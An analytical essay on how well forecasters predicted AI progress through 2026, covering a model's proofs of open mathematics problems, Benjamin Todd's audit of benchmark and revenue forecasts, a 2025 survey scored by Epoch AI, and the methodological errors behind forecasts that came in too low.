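Epoch AI had called it plausible that AI would prove substantial results without help before 2030, but gave no specific date. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems from an unreleased version of Astra. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the list. The model disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns whether certain algebras determine the groups they come from. It also showed that non-sofic groups exist, settling a central question in group theory. The tokens for all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the price of an earlier model. Astra then wrote each proof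 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

OpenAI's Noam Brown said at the time that the model had failed on other major problems, including the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. In September AI solved one of those, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

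Epoch AI's report was wrong about the order of events as well as the date. The mathematicians it quotes expected AI to check calculations, test conjectures and formalize their proofs, while people supplied the direction and the insight. For the ten August problems, the model found the arguments and formalized them, and people, with its help, turned them into readable manuscripts. AI may now be weaker at writing than at finding proofs. Ajeya Cotra had forecast that AI probably couldn't write a paper for a top mathematics journal in 2026, and several people told her that it still couldn't explain its results well enough.

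Almost no one had expected this. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted it in July 2025, but Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

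A median that turns out 28 years too late is a bad miss, though it doesn't show how many respondents thought an early date possible. Todd's 7% estimate is easier to judge. Events given a 7% chance should happen about one time in 14, so a single miss proves little, but Todd himself calls the estimate "woefully off".

Models' skill at mathematics isn't typical of their abilities in general. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Jaeho Lee, Epoch AI, September) gave Astra 170 on a mathematics version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and 164 on a software version. That gap is about five months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. A forecaster who judged AI in general by its mathematics would overestimate its other abilities.

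### Todd's audit

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, published the widest check so far. He scored 18 months of forecasts, including those he made on LEAP, a forecasting panel, in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% (and 97% in 2030) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming-contest problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
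| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
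| Annualized revenue of the leading AI companies, end of 2026 | Todd: $225 billion | Probably lower |

Todd was more optimistic about the first two benchmarks than most of the panel, but his forecasts were still far too low. He says his time-horizon forecast is on track, but the margin looks small. If the horizon was three hours in mid-September and doubles every four months, it will be about 5.5 hours at the end of December, just inside his range of five to nine. His revenue forecast is the only one that may be too high. At the 5.5-fold annual growth of the first nine months, revenue would rise from $105 billion in August to about $185 billion by the end of the year.

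According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. He says leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. His claim about company leaders has less evidence behind it than the others, because he offers it as a rule of thumb without a list of dated statements and outcomes.

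One example does fit his rule. OpenAI called 2025 the "year of agents", and by December many people were mocking the phrase. Within a few months, many software engineers found that coding agents had become reliable enough to be extremely useful.

*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development, has been one of the most accurate forecasts. Events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed it predicted, so a development it places a year ahead would take 13 to 17 months. Revenue, however, has grown faster than the scenario predicted.

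Todd's finding that people underestimate AI doesn't hold for every forecast. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest surveyed 421 people about the coming year, and Epoch AI later scored their forecasts with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents were early in their AI careers, and half expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Best score when asked | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
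|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (1 is the level of a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

These forecasts were good, though the one for FrontierMath was too high. The respondents expected a higher score by the end of 2025 than Todd later expected by the end of 2026. Respondents who thought human-level machines would arrive after 2030 forecast the benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected them sooner, so accuracy on next year's scores is little help in judging who is right about when such machines will arrive.

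The same forecasters did worse on questions other than benchmarks. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating from medium to high for its models helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They had less data to extrapolate for these questions than for the benchmarks, as they did for revenue, which grew nearly twice as much as they expected.

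### Why so many forecasts were too low

Todd traces his own errors to method, and other forecasters could have made the same ones.

In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster growth that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. Suppose a time horizon doubles every seven months on the old trend and every four on the new one. Over 16 months it grows 4.9-fold or 16-fold, and the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 8.8-fold. That forecast is too low by a factor of 1.8 if the new trend holds, and too high by the same factor if the old one returns. Averaging is a reasonable way to limit the worst error, but the result matches neither trend. A forecaster unsure which trend applies would do better to give both numbers and a probability for each.

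His second error was to treat percentage points as equal steps, a mistake that the logit scale corrects. For example, the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% shortly before o3 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, roughly 13 months later. Adding points at that pace would have predicted about 66% for mid-September 2026, while a straight line on the logit scale would have predicted about 87%, much closer to the actual 94%. A line through two points is a crude forecast, though, and this one depends on where it starts. Starting from o3's 24% in December 2024, both methods predict only a little over 50%.

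Todd's third mistake was to think that doing well on a test with known answers is still far from making discoveries. Epoch AI had a related worry, that models might solve problems with numerical answers by brute force, so a high score would exaggerate their mathematical reasoning. If so, models should have saturated FrontierMath long before they proved anything new. But the ten solutions of August came out a few weeks before Astra saturated Tier 4.

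Models now answer nearly every question with a known answer, so the new tests consist of open ones. Epoch AI keeps a list of 50 unsolved research problems whose solutions a program can check, and AI had solved only six of them by September. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a set of 68 problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget.

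Some of the surprise also came because nobody had asked the models these questions before. After OpenAI published its list, people gave the question about non-sofic groups to two models already on sale, and both produced a proof in an ordinary chat. Forecasters who watched only published results saw what people had tried, which lagged behind what the models could do.

Most people also give ranges that are much too narrow. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked his readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer, and they could answer with ranges as wide as 0% to 100%. When asked how an AI system would rank in a programming contest by 2027, readers gave ranges so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them can be right, whatever happens.

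### How much the record can support

Todd's audit covers a year and a half, and Steinhardt's forecasts have run for three and a half of their seven years. The misses are also closer to one large surprise than to several, because training models to reason with reinforcement learning raised mathematics and programming scores at about the same time. A forecaster who didn't foresee this would have missed on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the Olympiad together. A slowdown in the same kind of training could make many forecasts too high at once.

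The questions also favour AI, because forecasters choose things they can define and check. In January, Cotra listed five tasks she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by December 2026 and five she gave a 20% chance. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) scored them in August. AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad, where several systems got full marks. It had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel. Of the five harder tasks, it had done only the mathematics paper, and only in spirit.

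No one had reported an AI organizing a child's birthday party from start to finish, though Cotra thought it should be easy. AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding. She estimates that the milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than she expected. She also points out that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

The economy has changed much less than benchmark scores have. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. This is weaker evidence about their judgement than their misses are, because national statistics rarely change much in 18 months and a forecast of little change is usually right. AI revenue is the one economic figure in the record that forecasters repeatedly put too low. It measures what customers pay for AI, which can rise long before their own output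 does.
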